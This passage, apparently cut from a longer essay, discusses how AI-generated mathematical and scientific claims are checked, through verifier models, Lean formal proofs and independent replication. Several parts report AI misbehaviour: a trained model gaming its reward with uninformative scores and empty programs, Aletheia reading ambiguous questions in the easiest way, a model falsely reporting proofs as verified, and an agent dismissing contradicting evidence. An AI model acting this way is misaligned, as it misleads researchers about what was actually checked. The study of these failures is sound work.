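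The rewriting helped, since without it the model rejected 11% of correct AIME solutions and accepted 12% of wrong ones. The whole procedure cost roughly $650 per problem at the prices of the time, though a cheaper first round of checks could cut this to about $200.

### What a rival answer adds

Suppose a model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 4 or by 6. One solution adds the 25 multiples of 4 to the 16 multiples of 6 and answers 41. Another subtracts 8 from that sum and answers 33. Someone who reads only the first solution may miss the error, because both counts and the addition are correct. Comparing the two solutions shows that they differ over the 8, so the reader only has to check whether the first one counted any numbers twice. It counted the multiples of 12 twice, so 33 is right.

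According to Zhao and colleagues, comparison works mainly because a disagreement between two solutions shows a language model where to look for an error. Models often overlook an error when they have to search for it, but can recognise it when someone points to its location.

Separate scores can also be too generous to be useful. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model rated 15 of its 16 solutions 10 out of 10, so it had to choose among those 15 more or less at random. When a judge compares two answers directly, being equally generous to both doesn't affect which one it prefers. Singh and colleagues therefore had models compare solutions in a tournament, with most of the later matches between solutions of similar rank. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight fixes for each of 300 real software problems. The first fix worked 26.3% of the time, the one it rated highest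 28.3%, and the one that won the tournament 33.3%.

Some models are also bad at comparing solutions. Zhao and colleagues built a test from cases that had caused trouble in their own experiments, each with one right and one wrong solution. GPT-4o identified the right one only 43% of the time, worse than guessing, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did so 84.5% of the time.

Comparing answers can also show the user which one is better without showing that it is right. On 4 of the 15 AIME problems, none of Gemini's 200 solutions had the right answer, so the winner had to be wrong. And if every solution contains the same mistake, there is no disagreement to help the user find it.

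### Learning to judge and learning to solve

Training a model to judge can also improve its answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of each of three small Qwen models, one to solve mathematics problems and the other only to say whether its own solutions were right. On average across six tests, the copies trained to judge solved about as many problems as the others. For the largest model, the scores were 38.4% and 38.9%, and the copy trained to judge used about a quarter as much text.

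Learning to solve problems did less to improve judgment. On solutions written by another model, the smallest Qwen model judged correctly 45.6% of the time before training, 46.0% after learning to solve and 62.3% after learning to judge. The middle-sized model became a worse judge after learning to solve, but both kinds of training improved the largest model's judgment by about the same amount. This may help explain why strong solvers are not always good verifiers, although these models have at most 7 billion parameters.

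The labels in this experiment came from reference answers. Chen and colleagues gave the models equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to judge, so a model that marked every solution right would have received only half the possible reward. They also left out any problem on which every attempt was wrong, because such problems are usually too hard to teach the model anything. The models therefore got no practice with problems they consistently fail to solve, which are the most likely to lead to a confident wrong theory.

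Singh and colleagues simultaneously trained a model to write programs and compare them, and found two ways it could cheat. It could give every program a middling score, which avoided large errors but was uninformative. It could also write empty programs and earn rewards for rejecting them, which was easy. The researchers stopped this by rewarding only scores close to the truth and using only pairs with at least one correct program. Both fixes required tests to show which programs worked.

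Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, went further by using no labels in training. Qwen3-4B answered questions, checked each answer several times in each of three ways, and kept only the answers that passed every check. Training on these answers raised its accuracy by 10.0 points on one mathematics competition and 6.7 on another. In programming, training on the filtered answers helped, but training on unfiltered ones made the model worse.

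This is good evidence that a model's checks can be informative even when nobody supplies the answers. But accepted answers only need to be better on average than rejected ones to improve a model, while a researcher with a single theory needs to know how often an accepted answer is wrong. Lee and Liang themselves needed tests with known answers to find out whether their method had worked.

### Seven hundred open problems

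DeepSeek's verifier and the small Qwen judges learned from outside labels, and a false "yes" lowered their reward. They also worked on problems where an error can be located in a particular line. Zhao and colleagues used no such training, but they had known answers, so they could measure how often the checks were wrong. A research claim may have steps that a model can check, but nobody has an answer key for it, and error rates from competition problems may not apply.

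*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system in which a generator proposes a solution, a verifier looks for flaws and a reviser repairs them. All three use a version of Gemini, and they continue until the verifier approves or the attempts run out. The team found that the model could recognise flaws it had missed while writing if it checked the finished solution separately from the reasoning that led to it. This may be because long reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is, much as Claude's draft did in Schwartz's project.

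Aletheia can also decline to answer. On one set of PhD-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems, and more than 82% of those solutions were correct. On the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench, an earlier version answered 29 of the 30 problems and scored 96% on them.

In December 2025, the team ran Aletheia on 700 questions by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report that its verifier approved solutions to 212 of them. Mathematicians could clearly mark 200 of these as right or wrong:

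| Human verdict on the approved solutions | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to what Erdős meant | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

The verifier spared a small group of experts from reading answers to the other 488 problems, but its approval was weak confirmation. If we leave out 12 ambiguous cases and assume that the verifier rejected no meaningful solutions, it approved an answer to 187 (28%) of the 675 problems for which Aletheia had no meaningful solution. Its approval therefore had a likelihood ratio of at most 3.6, and raised the chance of a meaningful solution from 1.9% to 6.5%.

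Much of the contrast with the Olympiad problems exists because Aletheia rarely produced a right answer to the Erdős problems, so it had few to approve. The December version was also weaker than later ones.

The arguments in the 50 technically correct solutions held but answered a different question, as with GPT-5's criterion in Hsu's paper. Some problems contained an ambiguous term or a copying error that made them trivial. One was copied accurately from a paper in which Erdős himself had misstated it. Feng and colleagues also observed that Aletheia tends to interpret an ambiguous question in whichever way is easiest to answer. A verifier that interprets the question the same way will not detect the error.

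Of the 13 meaningful solutions, nine were already in the literature, sometimes as a passing remark. The team had at one stage counted nine new results, but reduced this to four, two of them only partial, as experts found earlier work. All of these reductions concerned novelty, and a verifier can't determine from a proof alone whether it has already been published. Searching the literature led Aletheia to invent papers less often, but it still credited real papers with theorems they don't contain.

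Even the experts did not always agree on whether to accept a solution. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first solution to problem 1051. Four accepted it and one did not, because it relied on "standard comparison theorems" without giving details. They still disagreed after discussing it.

### Ten unpublished lemmas

Two months later, Aletheia did much better on First Proof, a set of ten problems from mathematicians' own research that they had solved but not yet published. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that two versions of Aletheia offered solutions to the same six problems and none to the other four. For each of the six, most of the experts accepted at least one version's solution, though on one problem two of the seven experts thought the proof lacked necessary detail.

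The six successes are based on the better of two attempts, which the team chose using its own expertise. Of all 12 solutions that Aletheia submitted, nine (75%) were correct, compared with 6.5% of the approved Erdős solutions. The problems were different and this set had only ten, but the improvement is large.

In one of the three failures, a flaw survived two stages of checking. Aletheia's verifier approved a solution to problem 7, and Gemini 3 Deep Think then rated it fixable and revised it in a final review. The revised proof still relied on a rule about the shapes of spaces that holds only under a condition the proof had not established. The problem's authors described this tempting mistake in their official comments. In another failure, one version used an outdated definition of a technical term, and the review marked its answer correct.

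Aletheia's best results go beyond these tests. It worked out a family of constants in arithmetic geometry without human help, using methods from a field that the mathematicians who posed the question didn't know well. Tony Feng checked the result, wrote the paper and took responsibility for it. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), OpenAI was releasing solutions to open problems by August 2026 with certificates from Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof mechanically.

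## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts: what was checked, and by what

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with results from a model it had not released. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge, the company had Lean proofs of 300 main results, enough for about 42% of the manuscripts. The others contain only ordinary written proofs, which someone has to read to check. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes how OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error less than 24 hours after publication; none of the three had a Lean proof.

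An average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Most results came from one prompt to one AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives OpenAI's own breakdown, in which the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and had something to publish on roughly 9% of them.

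### How Lean checks a proof

A written proof leaves out steps that a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof includes every step, so that a computer can check each one against the rules of logic and the foundations of mathematics, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and formalizing that proof took about 20 work-years.

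In Lean, the author writes the statement of a theorem and then its proof. Lean turns the proof into an expression that spells out which rule or earlier theorem justifies each step. A small program called the kernel checks every step against a fixed set of rules. It accepts the proof only if every step follows them; otherwise, the file fails to compile.

Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. If a and b are even, then a = 2k and b = 2m for some whole numbers k and m, so:

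a + b = 2k + 2m = 2(k + m)

The result is twice a whole number, so it is even. The kernel checks that each replacement follows from a definition or a law of arithmetic. If the proof had 2(k − m) by mistake, no law would justify replacing 2k + 2m with it, and the kernel would reject the proof. A person on page 150 of a long paper can easily miss a slip this small.

Lean's kernel receives only the statement and the proof. It has no conversation to draw on and no training on what people like to hear, so it checks a chatbot's proof the same way as a famous mathematician's, and a theorem that passes is proved. According to the contributor instructions for one Lean project on Reservoir, an index of Lean software, an "adversarial agent cannot poison the library" because the kernel rechecks everything contributors submit.

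This also makes it safe to try again. If a model sends Lean ten thousand faulty proofs and then a good one, Lean's acceptance of the good one is as strong evidence as it would have been on the first try. With a lenient verifier, repeating a question until the answer is "yes" makes the "yes" worthless as evidence. A rejection by Lean is weak evidence against a theorem, since it shows only that the submitted proof doesn't work.

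Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing step and add their own axioms, so a reader still has to check that a proof contains no "sorry" and no unexpected axioms. Lean's kernel has also had at least one bug that could let a false proof through. Running the proof through a second, separately written kernel is a good precaution, because the same bug is unlikely to be in both.

Formal proofs were rare until recently because they were so laborious to write, but AI now does most of the writing. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can check their own papers. Formal proofs can draw on Mathlib, a shared library with nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions, according to Hales.

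### Whether the statement is the right one

The kernel checks a proof against the statement it receives. Nothing in Lean compares that statement with the problem that mathematicians had in mind, so a person has to do it. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the Xena blog, gives a neat example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem concerns the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and someone might write it in Lean as follows:

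for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will still compile the statement, but it will reject any attempted proof.

A model asked to prove or disprove this version could easily disprove it by offering the zeros as a counterexample, and Lean would accept the disproof. Someone who didn't read the statement carefully might then announce that Fermat was wrong. Many of the Erdős solutions that Aletheia's verifier approved had a similar fault, as did GPT-5's criterion in Hsu's paper, because the reasoning was valid but applied to a different question.

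A misstatement that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous than one that makes it false, because a false theorem can't be proved. A finished proof can therefore sometimes be evidence that the statement is right. Axiom, an AI company, recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite groups. The list includes one-off groups, called sporadic groups, with complicated definitions. If one definition were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked these definitions carefully, and he considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct.

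How much a reader has to check varies enormously:

| Statement in Lean | What a reader must check, beyond Mathlib |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's theorem on the zeros of the zeta function | 9 lines |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture (an open problem in geometry; statement only) | More than 10,000 lines |

Leech and colleagues point out that the nine-line statement leaves little room for rigging, because it uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function. The other two statements need long chains of definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. Even so, reading 5,600 lines is much less work than checking all of Axiom's proof, which imports more than 250,000 lines.

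The reader also has to check that the Lean theorem is the paper's main theorem. According to Xena, 290 of OpenAI's theorems had Lean code in November. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One such paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard says is already an impressive achievement. The code proves the corollary, but the conjecture still depends on the written argument. Buzzard notes that OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and he suspects that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete.

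According to Leech and colleagues, four days after the release nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote that for many of the papers nobody had checked this systematically, though he had no reason to expect the checks to fail. These checks are much quicker than refereeing. For an earlier OpenAI release of ten results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a file that lists the twelve main theorems, where to find each one and which axioms it uses. To check the translation into Lean, a reader has to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

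### A proved theorem and an unchecked paper

If the formal statement is right and Lean has accepted a proof, the theorem is true. The accompanying paper may still contain mistakes, because the Lean proof may take a different route. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof of the theorem OpenAI announced in September doesn't correspond to the written one. The theorem concerns "blow-up", in which a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow breaks down after a finite time.

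A model can easily cause such a mismatch without intending to mislead. If it is asked for a Lean proof of a theorem and a step in the written argument doesn't work, it can complete the task by finding a different argument, and the result won't show that the original step was faulty. This doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters to anyone who uses a lemma from the written paper elsewhere, because Lean may never have checked that lemma.

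A faithful translation has to resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving them is in general harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem (deciding whether a given program will ever stop). The result covers all possible texts, so a translator may still do well on nearly every paper that mathematicians write. Their examples of real mistranslations are better evidence about current practice, but they don't establish how common mistranslation is.

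### The manuscripts without Lean proofs

More than 400 of the 722 manuscripts had no Lean proof of their main result when OpenAI released them. In its announcement, the company mentioned Lean proofs for "many" of the results and promised more, but it didn't explain how anyone checked the rest before publication. We can't infer the method from OpenAI's earlier releases either, because the company has used several different methods.

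In February 2026 OpenAI published attempts at all ten First Proof problems, the same set that Aletheia tried. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that part of the checking consisted of exchanges between an internal model and ChatGPT. After experts commented, OpenAI thought at least five of the attempts were probably correct, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong. In May, by contrast, OpenAI privately asked outside mathematicians, including Daniel Litt, Will Sawin and Timothy Gowers, to verify a proof about the unit distance problem, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. The problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

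Lean checked the ten results of August. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes the company's explanation that people wrote the manuscripts with help from the same model that had found the arguments, and that the model then formalized them. The model was involved in every stage, but Lean's kernel made the final check. noze adds that anyone can repeat the checks, including one with an independent kernel. The release lists its review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that human peer review had not begun.

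The checking method matters because the model attempted so many problems. Suppose it wrote convincing but wrong proofs for 3,600 of the 4,000 problems. If the checker accepted only 2% of them, the release would contain 72 wrong results. The 2% is hypothetical, and it would be an excellent rate for a verifier without Lean; Aletheia's verifier did far worse on the Erdős problems. If a result has a Lean proof and the Lean statement correctly matches the original problem, the number of failed attempts doesn't matter.

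We can't tell from the corrections so far how many of the written proofs are wrong. Leech and colleagues counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 that needed repairs by 10 October, and they consider repairs normal for mathematics at this level. Buzzard gave the same number of withdrawals in mid-November. Three is a small share of the release, but the papers are long and mostly new to everyone, and the count includes only errors that someone had read closely enough to find by then.

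### One sign error, three withdrawals

A single sign error led to all three withdrawals. According to the notice that Retraction Watch cites, the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in two dependent manuscripts. One of the three is about a special case of the Hodge conjecture for certain eight-dimensional spaces.

A wrong sign can do this much damage because arguments often need two quantities to cancel. Suppose a proof adds contributions of 3 and −3 to get zero, then constructs an object by a method that works only if the total is zero. If the second contribution is really +3, the total is 6, the construction fails, and the object may not exist. A second paper that relies on the object can then reason correctly throughout and still leave its conclusion unproved, though the conclusion may still be true.

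A reader who checks only the second paper won't find the problem, because it is in the first. This affects some of the most important results in the release. One manuscript settles a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation, such as y² = x³ − 2, has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers. The new proof is 62 pages long and relies on two other manuscripts from the release. Nobody had confirmed either of those two when Leech and colleagues reviewed them.

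If we guess that each of these three manuscripts has a 5% chance of containing a fatal error, independently of the others, the chance that all three are sound is 0.95³, or about 86%. The proof about Hilbert's problem holds only if they all are. If an expert spent weeks confirming every line of the 62 pages, the chance would rise only to about 90%, because the two papers the proof relies on would still be unchecked.

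When one of OpenAI's manuscripts cites another, the citation shows that the model used the earlier result but gives no further reason to believe it, because the same model produced both results and the manuscripts came out on the same evening. Mathematicians also build on one another's unrefereed work, but a theorem usually gathers citations over years, and many of the people who cite it have had reason to study the proof.

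Lean limits this kind of spread of errors. A Lean proof that uses a lemma must either include the lemma's proof or list the lemma as an assumption, so readers can see what the theorem depends on without searching the references. Four other manuscripts in the release cite the theorem about the zeta function, which has a Lean proof. They may contain other errors, but they won't inherit one from that theorem as stated in Lean.

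### Running a proof again, and proving it again

The zeros of the zeta function, the inputs for which its value is 0, determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter here are complex numbers with a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved at the time of the release, is that all of these have real part exactly 1/2. Before the release, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from thin regions at the edges of that range, which narrow as the imaginary part grows in size. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, that none of these zeros has one below 1/8. It follows that the number of primes below x differs from the predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8).

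The written proof is 199 pages long. Leech and colleagues report that someone outside OpenAI reran the Lean version soon after the release and got the same result. That person didn't need to follow the argument or trust OpenAI, because anyone who understands the zeta function and a little Lean can read the nine-line statement, and Lean's kernel checks the proof.

Until somebody else runs the Lean files, the only evidence that they compile is the word of whoever published them, so a rerun is useful even though the kernel always applies the same rules. A false "verified", like the ones Schwartz got from Claude, would soon be discovered because a second person can run the file and see whether it compiles.

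Checking very large proofs this way takes a powerful computer. Before announcing its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at it. He tried to compile the 13 million lines in a sandbox, because code written by an AI could in theory delete his files, but his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the work until he had seen it compile. The company then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled.

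Outsiders can also confirm a result by finding their own proof. Andreas Maier reported in November 2026 that they had done this for a faster method of multiplying large matrices, one of the release's most practical claims. A new proof tests more than a rerun does. The people who write it have to decide for themselves what the theorem says, so they are likely to notice a misstatement that a rerun would reproduce. They can also avoid a faulty step in the original, or discover that it can't be avoided. But a new proof takes far more effort, because it requires experts who understand the subject.

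Similarly, Sawin later improved the AI's construction for the unit distance problem. Someone who improves a construction has to understand why it works, and would probably notice if it didn't.

### The mathematicians' complaints and OpenAI's answer

The Verge spoke to more than three dozen mathematicians, who used words such as "overwhelming", "surreal" and "unprecedented", according to Signal Desk. OpenAI needed a few hours of computing per result, and critics object that the work of checking falls on everyone else. Scientific American expected it to take months just to work through the results and find which ones contain new ideas, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

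On the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on another writer's assessment that most or perhaps all of the papers were hard to read, even for experts. One reader had asked Claude for a clearer version of a paper and got it, so the writer wondered why OpenAI hadn't done the same. Readability affects correctness because careful reading is the main way to find errors in a manuscript without a Lean proof, and people are less likely to read carefully if the text is hard to follow.

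TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that researchers also objected to the model being closed. OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results. Outsiders can check a proof by hand or with Lean, but they would need the model to learn how often it produces wrong proofs. Knowing that would help them judge the manuscripts that nobody has read yet.

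More Lean proofs would answer the question of correctness, but specialists in formal proof are wary of rushing to produce them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI's help and broadly support formalizing the whole subject. But they are "deeply concerned" by calls to do it as quickly as possible, which they think is more likely to cause lasting damage than merely to waste resources. One example of the risk is the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof rests on a large AI-written library with definitions that people haven't carefully checked.

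OpenAI presents the release as a way to advance mathematics and says it drew on advice from an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. It set up procedures for revising and citing the papers, and used them the next day for the withdrawals. It also disclosed how many problems the model had attempted, which is needed to estimate how many wrong proofs the checking had to catch. It promises better citations and clearer writing in future releases, and plans to fund workshops and conferences where mathematicians can study major AI-produced results. It is also working towards releasing the model itself, and in the meantime will add Lean proofs to the collection as it obtains them. Somebody will still need to compare the statement in each Lean proof with the original problem.

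## What makes a check independent

Few scientific claims can be checked in Lean. For the rest, a second opinion has to come from a source whose errors have different causes from any errors in the claim.

Two good independent checks still agree on most claims, because both are usually right. An independent check must also be accurate to be useful. A coin toss is independent of everything, but its result has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it is no evidence for or against a claim.

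### What a check can share with a claim

A check can inherit a mistake in at least six ways:

| What the check shares with the claim | What removes it | What that costs |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | A fresh context | Someone has to write the claim out in full, and the verifier loses useful background |
| The model | A different model | The new model may be a worse judge |
| The training data | A calculation, a formal proof or a measurement | The claim has to be precise enough to calculate, prove or measure |
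| The method | A second derivation or a different instrument | Someone has to know another method, and it may be less accurate |
| The evidence | New observations | Money and time, and some events never happen again |
| An interest in the answer | Hiding which answer anyone wants, or asking someone with nothing to gain | The time of experts who have their own work to do |

Removing one source of dependence leaves the others in place. Stephen Hsu gave GPT-5's derivation to Gemini and Qwen-Max, which had different weights and no access to his conversation with GPT-5. But they had been trained on many of the same physics papers, and they checked the same derivation instead of deriving the result another way.

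New data can share a fault with old data if the same equipment produced both. In September 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos from CERN had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. They repeated the measurement that autumn with much shorter pulses, which ruled out one possible error, and got the same result. The main cause of the false result was a loose optical fibre in the timing system, which had affected both runs. ICARUS, another experiment in the same laboratory, didn't depend on that fibre and found that neutrinos travel no faster than light.

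Software that fills in missing measurements creates a less visible problem. In *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (Öz, 2026), the computational biologist Thomas Burger distinguishes AI output that researchers test from AI output that they use as data. If a model suggests a useless drug, the researchers waste an experiment, but if it invents a measurement, that measurement becomes part of the evidence for their conclusion, and they may have trouble noticing.

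A checker can still favor one answer even when everything else about the check has changed. If a user opens a new chat with another company's model and asks it to confirm a breakthrough, the request reveals which answer the user wants. Hiding the author's identity, as eggsyntax recommends, helps with this. A rival researcher would prefer the claim to be wrong and will look harder for faults, but may also raise some that aren't real.

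### Several routes to one conclusion

The philosopher William Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) is a classic account of why independent routes to a result matter. Wimsatt calls a result robust if people can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. An argument gets weaker with each added step, because every step has to hold. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being sound, the whole argument has only a 60% chance. Adding separate arguments for the same conclusion strengthens the case, because only one of them has to be sound. With three arguments that each have a 60% chance and fail independently, the chance that at least one is sound is about 94%.

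Wimsatt also warned that the independence may be an illusion. His example was a series of mathematical models that seemed to show that natural selection between groups of animals, rather than between individuals, could hardly ever matter. The models looked different but shared simplifying assumptions that made selection between groups look weak. Their agreement followed from those assumptions, so it added little evidence about animals.

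Kohli's formula for a panel of language models, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r), roughly estimates how much agreement is worth in such cases. If n = 5 checkers give verdicts with a correlation of r = 0.8, they are worth about 1.2 independent checkers (5 ÷ 4.2).

The formula assumes that the checkers are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation, and that the user averages their verdicts. It also requires measuring the correlation separately for true claims and false claims. Otherwise, two highly accurate checkers would look strongly dependent because both usually get the answer right.

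It also doesn't give the chance that all the checkers are wrong together. Suppose each of the five accepts 20% of false claims. On a random 80% of claims they all give one shared verdict, and on the rest they decide independently. The correlation between their verdicts is then 0.8, and all five accept 16% of false claims. Their unanimous "yes" has a likelihood ratio of at most 6.2, compared with at most 5 for a single checker. Five independent checkers would all accept only 0.03% of false claims.

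### Witnesses who may be guessing

A report from a new source would seem to count for more than a second report from the old one. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that this isn't always so when nobody knows how reliable the sources are. In their model, a reliable witness always tells the truth, and an unreliable one answers at random. Let ρ be the chance that a witness is reliable, and let a be the chance that an unreliable witness says "yes", whatever the truth is. In the simplest case, two "yes" answers have these likelihood ratios:

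same witness twice: 1 + ρ ÷ ((1 − ρ) × a²)

two different witnesses: (1 + ρ ÷ ((1 − ρ) × a))²

If ρ and a are both 0.2, the ratio is 7.25 for two "yes" answers from the same witness and 5.06 for one "yes" from each of two witnesses. An unreliable witness would rarely say "yes" twice by luck, so the second "yes" is good evidence that the witness is reliable, which also makes the first more credible. With two different witnesses, each one's reliability is a separate question. Two answers from the same witness are stronger evidence whenever 2a + ρ/(1 − ρ) is less than 1, which can't happen if unreliable witnesses say "yes" at least half the time.

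Language models seldom meet the conditions that would justify asking the same one again. The lenient verifier in the astronomer's case accepted 70% of false claims. With a = 0.7 and the same ρ, two different witnesses give a ratio of 1.84, while asking the same witness twice gives only 1.51. Bovens and Hartmann also assume that an unreliable witness guesses afresh each time, whereas models tend to repeat their mistakes. If an unreliable witness always repeats its first answer, a second "yes" adds nothing, and the ratio of 7.25 in the first example falls to 2.25.

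François Claveau made the same criticism in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2013). When he replaced the random guessers with systematically biased sources, different sources again did better than repetition. But he found that when sources are only partly independent, making them more independent doesn't always strengthen the evidence.

### A fit found afterwards

In the invented example, the model adjusted its equation until the known planets fitted, then cited the fit as support. Astronomers once had a real formula of this kind. In the 18th century Johann Titius and Johann Bode noticed that the distances of most planets from the Sun, measured in units of the Earth's distance, were close to:

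distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^m

Here m is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars, 4 for Jupiter and 5 for Saturn, and Mercury is at about 0.4. When William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, its distance was 19.2, and the formula gives 19.6 for m = 6. In 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found the first asteroid, Ceres, at 2.8, the distance the formula gives for m = 3, where no planet was known. Neptune, discovered in 1846, is at 30.1, but the formula gives 38.8.

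Uranus was better evidence for the formula than the six planets that Titius and Bode started with. If a worthless formula had a one-in-twenty chance of predicting a new planet's distance so closely, the match would have a likelihood ratio of up to 20. The fit to the six known planets has a ratio not far above 1, because someone who is free to choose the formula can usually find one that fits them, whether or not there is a law behind them. A correction for Neptune, like the one in the astronomer's theory, replaces the formula's clearest failure with another fit of this kind.

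Philosophers disagree about whether it matters in itself that a hypothesis was proposed before the evidence was found. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes called the peculiar virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". On this view, evidence supports a hypothesis because of the logical relation between the two, which is the same whichever came first.

Patrick Maher argued the opposite in 1988 with a thought experiment. One person sees the results of 99 coin tosses, writes them down and predicts the hundredth. Another correctly predicts all 99, then makes the same prediction about the hundredth. The hypothesis and the data are the same in both cases, but nearly everyone would trust the second person more, because 99 correct predictions suggest a reliable method.

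According to John Worrall, whether data can test a theory depends on whether the theorist used them to build it. Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory of gravity predicts. Astronomers had known about a discrepancy since 1859, but when Albert Einstein derived the figure in 1915, his theory contained no number that he could have adjusted to produce it, so the old observation was a real test.

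Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober explain in *Prediction versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004) why timing is still a useful guide. A formula fitted to known data may be overfitted, meaning that it follows accidents in the data as well as the underlying pattern. Outsiders usually can't see how many versions the theorist tried, but a successful prediction is evidence that the final one isn't overfitted. Prediction has less of an advantage if they can see that the theorist took proper precautions against overfitting. A language model can try a hundred equations in minutes, so users who develop theories with one have good reason to choose the test before they start.

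### Evidence that doesn't change the answer

Independent evidence is useless if the person or model receiving it would have given the same verdict anyway. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied how AI agents treat results they obtained themselves. They connected GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B to tools for tasks mostly in chemistry and materials science. In one task, the agent had to identify metal ions in an unknown solution by adding reagents and watching for colours and solids.

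Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that researchers had every step labelled in 619 tasks done by AI agents. The agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the tasks and made claims they never tested in 53%. They changed their output in response to contradictory evidence in 26%. The 26% is a share of all the tasks, including any in which no evidence contradicted the agent, so it doesn't measure how often agents changed their output when they should have.

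The 68% figure may overstate the problem. The labelling rules counted every tool output as evidence, even a list of files. Agents also ignored evidence most often (82%) in routine procedures, which they generally handled well, and less often (60%) in tasks that required them to test hypotheses. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, did the labelling, but experts who reviewed 25 of the runs agreed with 95.7% of its labels. The appendix also gives conflicting figures for individual models. For example, the share of runs in which Claude revised a belief after contrary evidence is 41% in one passage and 4% in another.

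Individual runs are easier to interpret. One agent was working out a molecule's structure from its spectra and proposed that it was an isopropyl ester. It simulated that compound's spectrum, which had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had a signal from three. The agent wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." Two messages later, it submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer and attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation.

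Much stronger models have replaced all three. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 5.5. For each of 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells, they made one copy of the data without the evidence for the right answer and another that supported a different answer. The Claude agents were 95% accurate with the original data and 83% accurate with no data. When the data supported a different answer, the agents gave that answer 61% of the time and kept the original one 30%.

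By these figures, when an agent gives an answer, the odds that the data support that answer rather than the alternative rise by a factor of about 95/30, or 3.2. If only an agent reads the results, the user could therefore remain in doubt even after an experiment that settles the question.
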